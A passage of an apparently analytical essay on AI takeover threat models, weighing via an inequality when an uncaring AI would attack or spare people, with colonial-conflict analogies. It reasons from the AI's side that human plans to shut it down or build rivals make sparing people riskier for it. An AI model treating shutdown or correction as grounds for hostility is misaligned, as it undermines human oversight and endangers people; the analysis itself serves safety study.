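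But *b* may well be greater than *a*. Even if it cared nothing for people, Greenblatt's slow and quiet AI would leave them alone because attacking them would be risky. How long people stay safe then depends on how quickly the AI grows stronger and what it decides once an attack is no longer risky. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that only an AI that became overwhelmingly powerful very fast could leave people alive without worrying about them. People who expect AI to advance gradually should therefore expect a longer dangerous period.

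Being able to fight back can help or harm the weaker side. The Māori had guns and well-designed forts and held off larger British forces in several battles, which gave Britain a reason to negotiate. Aboriginal resistance in Tasmania seems to have provoked reprisals that helped destroy the people who resisted. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* concludes that even with centuries of hindsight, it is very hard to say what the Aztec emperor Moctezuma should have done about Cortés.

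In the inequality, defences that people would use only if attacked reduce *a*, which makes an attack less attractive. A plan to shut the AI down or build a rival to it reduces *b*, which makes leaving people alone more dangerous for the AI. The AI would have to tell the two apart, and people would have to convince it that they meant only to defend themselves. A promise may not be enough, since Britain deported the Acadians even though most of them had promised to stay neutral.
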